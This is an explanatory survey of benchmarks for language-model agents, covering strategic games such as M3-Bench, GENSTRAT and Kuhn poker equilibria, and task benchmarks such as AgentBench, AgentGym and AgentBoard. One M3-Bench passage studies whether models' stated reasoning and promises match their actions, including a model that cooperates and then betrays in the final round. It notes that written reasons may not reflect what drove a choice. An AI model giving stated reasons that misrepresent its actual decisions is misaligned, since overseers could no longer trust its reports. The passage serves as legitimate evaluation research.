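The organisers tested the agents on 14 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it needed. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the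 skill that most distinguished the best agents from the baseline.

Several teams said their agents did much better on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios, so the low average doesn't necessarily reflect a limit of the language model. The gap is still a good reason to use hidden scenarios, since the practice scores alone would have made the agents look more cooperative than they were.

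### Behaviour, reasons and messages: M3-Bench

All of these scores come mainly from what players do, so a model that cooperates because it values the partnership looks the same as one waiting for a good moment to betray. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart in *M3-BENCH* by scoring behaviour, stated reasoning and communication separately.

The benchmark has 24 games, six at each of four levels: single encounters, repeated encounters, group dilemmas, and games with hidden information. Xie and colleagues tested 11 models and 50 people, with and without messages where the game allowed it. Fixed rules score the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.5 grades the written reasons, and a language model sorts each message into one of 15 types, such as a promise, a threat or a deception. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the hidden-information games.

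| Player | Behaviour | Stated reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| Humans | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The models built for long reasoning have the best reasoning scores but poor communication scores, a pattern that Xie and colleagues call "overthink-undercommunicate". An outcome score would not show this pattern, because GPT-5 pro's behaviour score is slightly above the human score.

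Xie and colleagues also report that humans are much more consistent across the three scores than models are. This is clearly true of the reasoning models, but less so of the others. In the three hidden-information games with published scores, the standard deviation between the three scores averages about 3 points for both humans and Claude Opus 4.5. The statistic is also a weak test of honesty, because it measures only how similar the scores are. A player could score similarly for its promises and its actions without keeping its promises.

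One reproduced game is better evidence for the method. Kimi-K2-Thinking played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.1, and both knew when the game would end. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth.

| Rounds | Cooperative behaviour | Prosocial motive | Self-interest | Strength of commitment in messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 55 |
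| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 22 |

Its behaviour barely changed before the last round, but its stated reasons became more selfish and its promises vaguer. Someone reading them could have predicted the betrayal. The betrayal was not necessarily a fault, since the textbook solution is to betray from the first round.

The grades for reasoning and communication depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 is both a judge and a player, though Xie and colleagues found no significant favouritism towards any provider. They also compared the judge with three human experts on 200 episodes and found strong agreement. A harder problem is that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice. Xie and colleagues accept this and claim only to measure stated reasoning. Selfish reasons followed by a betrayal are a useful warning, but friendly reasons are much weaker evidence that a model will keep cooperating.

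## Comparing play with the best possible play

A solved game provides the absolute standard that win rates lack. Researchers solve a game by computing an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy is the safest way to play, because no opponent can push the player's average result below a fixed number, called the value of the game. *Student of Games* (2021) calls this property perfect defence.

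One can then measure how far a player falls short. Regret, the expected payoff lost by not choosing the best action, applies to a single decision. The calculations below assume that both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the game. Exploitability applies to a whole strategy σ:

exploitability(σ) = v\* − min over σ′ of v(σ, σ′)

Here v\* is the value of the game for the player, and v(σ, σ′) is the player's average payoff when the opponent uses strategy σ′. The minimum is the player's average payoff against an opponent who knows σ and plays a best response to it. Only equilibrium strategies have an exploitability of zero.

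### One decision in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, one of GTBench's ten games, is small enough to solve by hand. Two players each put one chip (the ante) in the pot and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can check (pass) or bet one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the ante. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

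*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) works out all the optimal strategies. The second player has only one. With a king, they always bet or call. With a queen, they call a bet one third of the time. With a jack, they never call, but they bluff one third of the time after a check. The first player has many optimal strategies, and in all of them they bluff with the jack one third as often as they bet with the king. If both play optimally, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

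Suppose the first player holds the queen and has to choose between betting and checking. The second player is equally likely to hold the jack or the king.

| First player's action | What happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | The jack folds (+1) and the king calls (−2) | −1/2 |
| Check | One time in three the second player checks (+1); otherwise the second player bets, and folding or calling both average −1 | −1/3 |

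Checking is better, so betting has a regret of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of a chip. If the second player bets after the check, folding and calling both lose 1 chip on average. The second player holds the king for three quarters of those bets, so a call wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise.

The second player faces the same odds when holding the queen against a bet. Folding and calling both average −1, so neither has any regret, and a second player who always folds the queen makes no mistakes by this measure. But a first player who notices the habit can bluff with every jack and check every queen and king. The bluff wins 1 against the queen and loses 2 against the king, for an average of −1/2, whereas checking the jack always loses 1. The first player gains half a chip in the third of hands where they hold the jack, so always folding the queen has an exploitability of 1/6.

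An equilibrium opponent would not exploit this habit, so the always-folding player would get exactly the value of the game, as a perfect player would. A model that breaks even with an equilibrium program may therefore still have weaknesses that another opponent could exploit.

### Familiar games and fresh ones

Kuhn's solution has been public for over 75 years, so a language model might play the game well from memory. Contamination, the presence of test material or its answers in a model's training data, is a particular problem for solved games because researchers have written more about the games they understand better.

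A small change to the rules can reveal that a model has memorised its play. Kuhn also solved versions of his game with other stakes. If the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, the first player should always open with a check, even with the king. A model that still bluffed with the jack, as in the usual solution, would be making a mistake.

GameBench addresses contamination by using games without published strategy guides, but any fixed set of games becomes more familiar once people write about it. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) instead use a program to generate new games. They first published the benchmark in May 2026 and have since revised it.

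The games are two-player, zero-sum betting games with hidden cards, a family that includes Kuhn poker. The generator randomises the deck, the hands, the betting rules and the scoring, and can add auctions, simultaneous moves and chances to peek at the opponent's cards. It also produces the rulebook given to the models. One game, for example, has eight cards and deals three to each player. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. At the end, a pair of jacks adds three points to a hand and each king subtracts three.

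Random rules often produce bad games, so the researchers tested each candidate game with random play. Among other things, they rejected games that took more than ten moves per player on average and games in which one seat won more than 65% of the decided deals. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed. They then picked 50 of these by repeatedly adding the game that differed most from those already chosen, according to six preliminary measures of complexity.

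The final version describes each game with five measures, which the researchers calculated from simulations without using any language model's results.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the choice between actions depends on what happens later in the deal |
| Opponent dependence | How much the choice between actions depends on who the opponent is |
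| Private information | How much a player gains by taking their own cards into account when planning |
| Precision | How much a player loses by slightly missing the best action, such as betting a little too much |

An agent can't have memorised the solution to a freshly generated game, but it can still use general knowledge of poker. Shadarevian and colleagues don't try to exclude that knowledge, because applying it to an unfamiliar game is part of what they want to measure.

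### Twelve models and 40,000 matches

Nine models played each other in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals. They played each deal twice with the seats swapped, so neither side benefited from better cards. Removing failed matches left 40,412 matches.

The ratings resemble GameBench's, but they use chips instead of wins. A gap of 1 between two models means the stronger one should finish a deal one chip ahead on average.

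| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |
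| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The broad tiers are clear, but the order of the top four is not. The September models have the widest intervals because each played only three to five opponents. Rating the models by wins instead of chips gives a somewhat different order, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two (1 would mean the same order).

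Harder games separate the models more. The gap between the best and worst models is 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 over the eight hardest, which is 1.7 times as large. Part of the increase comes from higher stakes, and adjusting for them lowers the ratio to 1.35. The researchers defined "hardest" partly by how well a game separated the models, but choosing games by temporal contingency alone gave a similar gap of 5.2 chips.

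The generator also made mistakes. Checks after the tournament found a bug that affected about 1% of matches, and 34 of the 50 rulebooks left out or misstated a detail. Both players read the same rulebook, so neither had an unfair advantage. Replaying the four most affected games changed no model's rank by more than one place.

### Break-even, with a few mistakes

All of these ratings are relative. To get an absolute standard, Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games, one of them with a negligible error, and had ten models play against equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models averaged −0.004 chips per deal, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to +0.28. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.32.

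The frontier models did about as well as anyone can, since nobody can beat an equilibrium on average when playing both seats. But the 1,080 matches were spread over ten models and 27 games, so each model played each game only four times, and the interval extends to an average loss of nearly a quarter of a chip.

The researchers also calculated the regret of 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games. This is stronger evidence because luck with the cards does not affect it.

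| Players | Decisions with zero regret, easiest third of games | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 98% | 93% |
| Weakest models | 89% | 69% |

GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret 99.1% of the time overall, and at least 98.6% of the time in each third of the games. The figures for the hardest third are the least certain because the researchers could score only two of its 16 games. The percentages also count all mistakes equally, whether they lose a tenth of a chip or several chips.

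None of the models randomised as the equilibrium does. The researchers gave each model the identical prompt ten times at decisions where the equilibrium mixes two actions, and the strongest models almost always chose the action the equilibrium plays more often. In Kuhn poker, this would mean always folding the queen to a bet, which loses up to 1/6 of a chip per hand. The potential losses were smaller in GENSTRAT's games. If all other moves followed the equilibrium, a best-responding opponent could gain about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra's departures from the equilibrium mix, 0.06 from the top tier's on average and 0.13 from the weakest models'. These figures cover only the decisions where the equilibrium mixes, so a model's total exploitability could be higher.

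Older models did much worse against near-perfect play. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o and o4-mini in two forms of poker, and all of them lost to CFR+, a program that approximates equilibrium play. The two studies used different games, so they don't show exactly how much models have improved.

### Telling the model how its opponent plays

Shadarevian and colleagues also tested how well models play against imperfect opponents. Three language models wrote complete strategy programs for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs, with or without the program's full strategy in their prompt.

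Seeing the strategy added 0.72 chips per game, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.30. On five solved games, the researchers could also compute the best and worst possible responses to each program. They gave the worst response a score of 0 and the best a score of 1.

| Model | Score with the strategy disclosed | Score with the strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
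| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to chance in the deals. The two stronger models could find a nearly perfect response to a strategy they had read. Their lower scores without it are understandable, because a single deal reveals little about how an opponent plays. Llama's score didn't improve with disclosure on these five games, so it apparently couldn't use the information there. Over all 20 games, it gained 0.45 chips from disclosure, but the interval runs from −0.55 to +1.53.

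Like VS-Bench's two measures, this experiment separates predicting an opponent from choosing a good response.

### Does the ranking hold in other games?

Before running matches on ten newly generated games, the researchers wrote down how strong they expected each model to be. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results. For ten card games without betting, the correlation between the original ratings and the results was 0.83. They also built six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for the individual games and was 0.95 for all six together.

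High correlations are easier to get when the models differ a lot. Five of the ten models in the six new games were frontier models and five were clearly weaker. A ranking that put the strong five above the weak five but ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76 with the original. The results for single games are therefore unremarkable, but the combined result is good evidence that the order within the groups also carries over to the new games.

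To check whether the ratings just reflect which models are better at everything, the researchers used LMArena's text leaderboard, which ranks models for general use. Its correlation with the combined results of the six games was 0.72. With LMArena score held constant, the betting games still predicted those results, with a partial correlation of 0.90. The interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because the sample has only ten models. The ratings were also no better at predicting results in games that resembled Kuhn poker or Leduc poker, a slightly larger game. Better predictions in those games would have suggested that models were winning by recognising poker.

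In the negotiation, stronger models claimed more of each deal for themselves. The amount they claimed had a correlation of 0.82 with the original ratings, while the total value the two sides created had a correlation of only 0.54. Skill at zero-sum games seems more closely related to how a model divides the gains than to how well it creates them.

### The case against equilibrium as a standard

An equilibrium player assumes the opponent will play as well as possible, but most opponents don't. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey et al., 2005) calls this worldview "pessimistic". In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium first player still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand to an opponent who always folds the queen, while a first player who bluffs with every jack wins 1/9 of a chip per hand against the same opponent.

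One of GENSTRAT's games shows how equilibrium play can lose chips against opponents who don't play the equilibrium. The game has three cards, and both players know who holds the queen. In equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times out of 13. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed. Its bluffs had no regret by the equilibrium standard, but Llama 3.3 70B called with the queen every time, and Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra ranks first overall but was nearly a chip per game below average in this game. GPT-5.4 found the same equilibrium but folded its queens, which was right because its opponents hardly ever bluffed.

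But exploiting an opponent is risky, because a best response can itself be highly exploitable if the player has misjudged the opponent (*StratFormer*, 2026). If the opponent who always folds the queen starts calling with it every time, the first player who bluffs with every jack goes from winning 1/9 of a chip per hand to losing 7/18.

Learning an opponent's habits also takes time. Hoehn and colleagues tested learning programs against six fixed opponents in Kuhn poker. The better method needed about 200 hands to come close to fully exploiting one opponent, and several hundred against most of the others. The programs could do better than equilibrium play much sooner, and about 50 hands of learning was reasonable for matches of various lengths. Specialist poker programs, such as the one in *AlphaExploitem* (2026), now learn to exploit weak play from records of many hands.

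Equilibrium is therefore a good standard for defence but not for taking advantage of mistakes. A benchmark can measure how well an agent exploits mistakes just as exactly if the opponent's strategy is known, as GENSTRAT did with its programs on the five solved games.

### Estimating how far ahead a model thinks

Behavioural game theory starts from how people actually play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that human departures from equilibrium are informative because they follow a regular pattern. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, apply this approach to 22 language models. They object that testing whether a model reaches an equilibrium doesn't explain why it fails, and assumes the perfect rationality it is supposed to test.

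Their method assumes that players think to different depths. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random. A level-2 player expects a mixture of those two, and so on. If action a has an expected payoff of U_k(a) for a level-k player, the probability of choosing it is

p_k(a) = e^(γ × k × U_k(a)) / Σ_b e^(γ × k × U_k(b))

where the sum covers all available actions. The number γ measures how consistently a player chooses the action with the higher payoff. Levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so the overall probability of the action is

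p(a) = Σ_k (τ^k × e^(−τ) / k!) × p_k(a)

Their example of a prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as MAgIC's but only two players. A level-1 player expects an average of 1.5 points from cooperating (3 or 0) and 3 from betraying (5 or 1). If γ is 1, this player betrays 82% of the time.

Jia and colleagues gave each model 13 small games, 30 times each, and looked for the τ and γ that made its choices most likely. They treat τ as the model's depth of reasoning.

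| Model | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE (3 billion parameters) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 |

GPT-o3-mini had the highest or joint highest depth in seven games, GPT-o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. The models' written reasoning suggests why they did well in different games. GPT-o1 usually chose the action with the best worst case, which suits competitive games. GPT-o3-mini tried to predict the other player's move, and DeepSeek-R1 assumed that the other player would pursue their own payoff. Longer reasoning was not associated with better decisions. In a game that researchers had previously tested on people, six models showed greater depth than the human participants.

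Prompts also changed the estimates. In an earlier version of the paper, Jia and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3 Opus's depth in the competitive game from 1.13 to 4.26 but lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51. Assigning a persona, such as a woman or an older person, also shifted some models' depth.

The method measures less than the name "reasoning depth" suggests. In a symmetric game with two actions, 30 trials produce only one proportion, which can't determine both τ and γ. A model that betrays 80% of the time could have a depth of about 1 and choose very consistently, or a depth of 3 and choose less consistently. Betrayal in a one-off prisoner's dilemma also has a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a model can get a high depth score there without thinking about the other player.

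In the cooperation game, a model that always cooperated would get a depth close to 0, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and the best result for both players. In the printed example, cooperating earns 8 against another cooperator and nothing against a player who plays safe. Playing safe earns 7 against a cooperator and 5 against another safe player. Against a random opponent, cooperating averages 4 and playing safe averages 6, so every level above 0 leans towards playing safe. Jia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 did well in these games because its training helped it to find mutual benefit, but if the formula applies as printed, its high score is better evidence of caution than of cooperation.

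The method is more useful for describing how a model departs from equilibrium than for ranking models. Jia and colleagues themselves warn that a higher score isn't always better. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) made a simpler comparison by giving six models the same rock-paper-scissors and prisoner's dilemma experiments that researchers had run with people. Reasoning models did better than general ones when the best move was obvious from analysis, but struggled to adapt to their opponents.

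### Large games, more players and repeated play

Most of the 23 games that Shadarevian and colleagues didn't solve are too large to solve on one machine, and they include most of the games that best separate the models. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta nearly solved one large, famous game, two-player limit Texas hold'em. A perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of the standard forced bet per hand against their strategy. But a benchmark that keeps generating new games would need a new solution for each.

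*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) explains that an equilibrium is relatively quick to compute in two-player zero-sum games, but that no efficient method is known for games with more players. The paper extends exploitability to those games to measure how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium. However, with three or more players, an equilibrium no longer protects each player individually. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, one player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other while all three remain in equilibrium. A low-regret score in Diplomacy or Werewolf would therefore mean much less than it does in two-player Kuhn poker.

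Repeated play is easier to set up. In the poker contest in *Game Arena* (2026), each pair of models plays 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000 in a full contest between ten models. The models see the history of all previous hands in an episode, including the cards of players who folded, so they have far more opportunity to adapt than in GENSTRAT's single deals. They are instructed in the prompt to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. But the contest ranks models by their results against each other, so a high rank could come from good adaptation or simply from better poker. *Poker Arena* (2026) separates the two more directly by changing what models can remember between sessions.

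Researchers could measure adaptation exactly by using a small solved game. For example, a model could play several hundred hands of Kuhn poker with slightly altered stakes against a hidden program. Researchers could then compute the best response to that program and count how many hands the model takes to approach it.

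## Success rates and partial progress: AgentBench, AgentGym and AgentBoard

Researchers score models on household chores, database queries and online shopping by checking whether the model finished the task or how far it got, because these tasks have no equilibrium to measure a model against. The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### AgentBench's eight environments

AgentBench has 1,091 test problems. For each environment, the table shows the metric, the average score of the 27 models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023, and GPT-4's score.

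| Environment | What the model does | Metric | Test problems | Average | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answers questions or changes files with Linux commands | Success rate | 144 | 10.8 | 42.4 |
| Database | Queries or edits tables in SQL | Success rate | 300 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from Freebase | F1 | 150 | 13.9 | 58.8 |
| Card game | Plays Aquawar against a script | Reward | 20 | 12.0 | 74.5 |
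| Lateral-thinking puzzles | Asks yes/no questions to uncover a strange story | Share of plot points found | 50 | 3.5 | 16.6 |
| Household | Does chores in ALFWorld, a simulated house | Success rate | 50 | 13.0 | 78.0 |
| Web shopping | Finds a product that fits a request | Reward | 200 | 30.7 | 61.1 |
| Web browsing | Chooses the next click or entry on a web page | Success rate per step | 177 | 11.6 | 29.0 |

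F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it found.

Only three of AgentBench's eight environments report a plain success rate for whole tasks. The puzzles use a kind of progress rate, and web shopping gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements. Tang and colleagues' description of AgentBench as a test of eventual success therefore applies to only part of the benchmark.

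### One puzzle point, nine shopping points

Web shopping would dominate a plain average of the eight scores, because models generally score highest there. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score s_i by m_i, the average for that environment over their 27 models:

overall score = (1/8) × Σ_i (s_i / m_i)

A model that equals the 2023 average on every task scores 1. GPT-4's overall score is 4.01, with, for example, 42.4/10.8 = 3.9 on the operating system task and 61.1/30.7 = 2.0 on shopping.

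One more point on the puzzles adds 1/(8 × 3.5) = 0.036 to the overall score, while one more point on web shopping adds 1/(8 × 30.7) = 0.004. The puzzle point counts almost nine times as much because the models of 2023 found the puzzles hard, not because the puzzles are nine times as important. Liu and colleagues kept the weights fixed so that later results would be comparable, which also preserves the imbalance. A perfect model would score about 10.1, with 3.6 coming from 50 puzzles and 0.4 from 200 shopping tasks.

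The weights affect one of the paper's conclusions. Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B share a base model, but Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that users had with OpenAI's models. Vicuna scored 0.93 overall and Llama 0.77, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that high-quality training conversations produce better agents. But Vicuna's lead depends on the puzzles, where it scored 8.0 and Llama scored 0. Without them, Llama leads by 0.88 to 0.74. Excluding 20 card games as well puts Vicuna ahead again, so these scores are weak evidence that better training data produces better agents.

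The gap between commercial and open models was much larger, with average scores of 2.15 and 0.51 respectively. Claude 2 scored 2.49, second to GPT-4, and the best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96.

### AgentBench after 2023

A later version, AgentBench-FC, keeps five of the eight environments and replaces the weighted average with a plain one. "FC" stands for function calling, in which the model picks a named tool and fills in its inputs instead of writing an action in free text. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this version to test commercial models and to train open ones by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training reinforces behaviour that earns rewards. The table shows success rates in percent.

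| Model | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 38.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 34.5 | 33.7 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 54.3 | 49.3 | 38.5 | 27.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.1 | 55.8 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 27.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained | 94.5 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 70.4 |
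| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 92.4 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 40.5 | 52.1 | 60.0 |

An online AgentBench leaderboard also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 58.9%. All these models predate the leading models of late 2026.

GPT-5's score of 33.7 for shopping isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 61.1 from 2023, because GPT-4's score is an average reward that includes partial credit, while GPT-5's counts only complete successes.

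A 3-billion-parameter model trained in these five environments beat GPT-5 on average. GPT-5 had only its general training and a prompt, so the result is weak evidence of which model would do better in an unfamiliar environment. On a separate test of function calling, training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's overall score only from 59.9 to 61.4.

### AgentGym as a test and a training ground

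AgentGym was designed for training from the start. It has 14 environments and 20,509 instructions, 1,160 of which are reserved for testing. It also includes two sets of successful trajectories, with 6,130 and 14,485 examples, from strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo and from paid annotators.

The environments include web shopping, ALFWorld, mazes, the word game Wordle, science experiments, a crafting game and several software tools. They contain 89 types of task, but 40 come from BabyAI, a grid world, and 30 from ScienceWorld, the set of science experiments. The database test BIRD takes a single round on average, so it hardly tests an agent's ability to act on feedback.

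Training begins with behavioural cloning, which makes a model more likely to produce the thoughts and actions in the recorded trajectories. Xi and colleagues then apply a method called AgentEvol, which alternates between two steps. The model first attempts a wider set of instructions across the environments. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(e, u, τ) × log π_θ(τ | e, u) ]

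Here e is the environment, u is the instruction, τ is the trajectory, r is its reward, and E is the average over the collected trajectories. Training raises a trajectory's probability more when its reward is higher.

Xi and colleagues run four rounds and mix the original trajectories into each one. They also set every reward below 1 to 0, so the model learns only from complete successes, and an attempt that earned 0.9 counts the same as one that earned 0.

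The table compares GPT-4-Turbo with three trained versions of Llama-2-Chat-7B. Before training, the Llama model scored 2.0 on household tasks and 0.5 on shopping.

| Environment | Test tasks | GPT-4-Turbo | Cloning, smaller set | Cloning, larger set | AgentEvol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | 200 | 15.5 | 66.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| Household | 200 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| BabyAI | 90 | 72.8 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 82.7 |
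| ScienceWorld | 200 | 14.4 | 26.4 | 74.5 | 38.0 |
| Crafting game | 100 | 77.0 | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| Maze | 25 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Wordle | 25 | 88.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| Film database | 20 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 |

AgentEvol beat cloning on the larger set in seven of the 11 environments tested, and it beat GPT-4-Turbo in four. The rise from 5% to 60% on the film database is only 11 more tasks out of 20, but that is too large to be luck with the sample. In ScienceWorld, training on more expert examples worked much better than practice.

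The model scored 65 in the crafting game when it practised on the wider set of instructions, and 49 when it practised only on those from the cloning stage. The additional instructions were new to the model but came from environments it had already encountered.

### What did the trained models learn?

Zhang and colleagues also trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-14B on one environment each. Training on web shopping raised the model's shopping score from 17.6 to 60.3 but lowered its household score from 8.7 to 0. However, the operating-system score rose from 26.0 to between 33.7 and 43.1 after training on any of the other four environments, so their conclusion that such specialists don't generalise is too sweeping.

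A model can also learn the wording of an environment instead of how to act in it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, here equivalent to behavioural cloning), tested for this by renaming the actions in 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym. They used synonyms in one version, such as "press" for "click", and meaningless symbols in another. The tasks stayed the same, and the prompt still described what every action did.

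A mid-sized AgentLM model, which its developers had trained on AgentBench trajectories, scored 61.2 on AgentBench's shopping tasks. Its score fell to 4.4 when the action names were replaced with synonyms and to 3.1 when they were replaced with symbols. In AgentGym's shopping environment, one trained model kept writing "click" after being told that only "find" and "press" were valid.

AgentGym's training had more mixed effects on Qwen3-14B:

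| Environment and model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, untrained | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Household, trained | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| ScienceWorld, untrained | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| ScienceWorld, trained | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| Web shopping, untrained | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Web shopping, trained | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

On household tasks, training raised the score by 4.5 points with the original names but lowered it with new ones. In ScienceWorld, about half of the gain remained with synonyms and about a sixth with symbols. Nearly all of the shopping gain remained, so what the model learned there depended little on specific words such as "click".

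Training can also damage abilities a model already has. Qwen3-14B solved every maze and every Wordle puzzle before training, but only 32% of each afterwards. Training on the trajectories may have replaced a better method that the model already used.

Renaming actions can also hurt untrained models. GPT-5-mini's score on AgentBench's shopping tasks fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when symbols replaced the action names. Comparing trained and untrained models is therefore more informative than looking at any single drop.

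Gu and colleagues also measure the preference for familiar names by offering each action under both its old name and a synonym. Interface Reliance is roughly the number of times a model uses the old name for each time it uses the synonym. The mid-sized AgentLM scored 15.5 on household tasks, a very strong preference, but 1.0 on shopping, where renaming the actions lowered performance most. The formula adds 1 to both counts, so a score near 1 can mean that the model used both names equally or that it hardly used either, which makes renaming the actions the more reliable test.

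### How AgentBoard measures progress

AgentBoard's nine tasks cover household chores, science experiments, a grid world, text adventures, planning puzzles, shopping, other web tasks, and tools for looking up or changing information. Ma and colleagues report both a success rate and a progress rate for each. The progress rate r_t after step t takes one of two forms:

r_t = max over i ≤ t of f(s_i, g)

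r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σ_k f(s_i, g_k)

The first form suits tasks where a program can compare the current state s_i directly with the goal g. In a spreadsheet task, for example, f measures how closely the cells match the finished table, from 0 to 1. The second form is for tasks with K subgoals, g_1 to g_K, which the researchers labelled by hand. For each subgoal, f is 1 if the program detects that the model has reached it and 0 otherwise.

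To "put a clean egg in the microwave", the model has to open the fridge, take the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. If the formula were applied literally, the finished task would score less than 1, because the model is no longer holding the egg at the end. The program presumably records each subgoal once it has been reached.

A fixed list of subgoals works only if every solution must reach the same subgoals in the same order, though the model may take detours between them. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the problems to meet this condition and shortened the text adventures to at most 15 subgoals each.

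To check the metric, four of the paper's authors rated trajectories in steps of 25 percentage points without seeing the automatic score. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate on all eight tasks they checked. This is good evidence that the program detects subgoals correctly, but weaker evidence that the subgoals are the right ones, because the raters had helped design the benchmark.

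### When success rates tie

Each cell below gives the progress rate first and the success rate second, in percent.

| Model | All nine tasks | Text adventures | Tool queries | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.0 / 47.9 | 52.4 / 35.0 | 85.1 / 68.3 | 76.5 / 39.0 |
| Claude 2 | 48.9 / 26.2 | 20.4 / 0 | 73.5 / 48.3 | 74.6 / 37.8 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 25.8 / 10.0 | 0 / 0 | 52.5 / 25.0 | 65.5 / 25.9 |
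| Mistral-7B | 24.6 / 3.9 | 11.0 / 0 | 51.0 / 3.3 | 68.2 / 13.9 |
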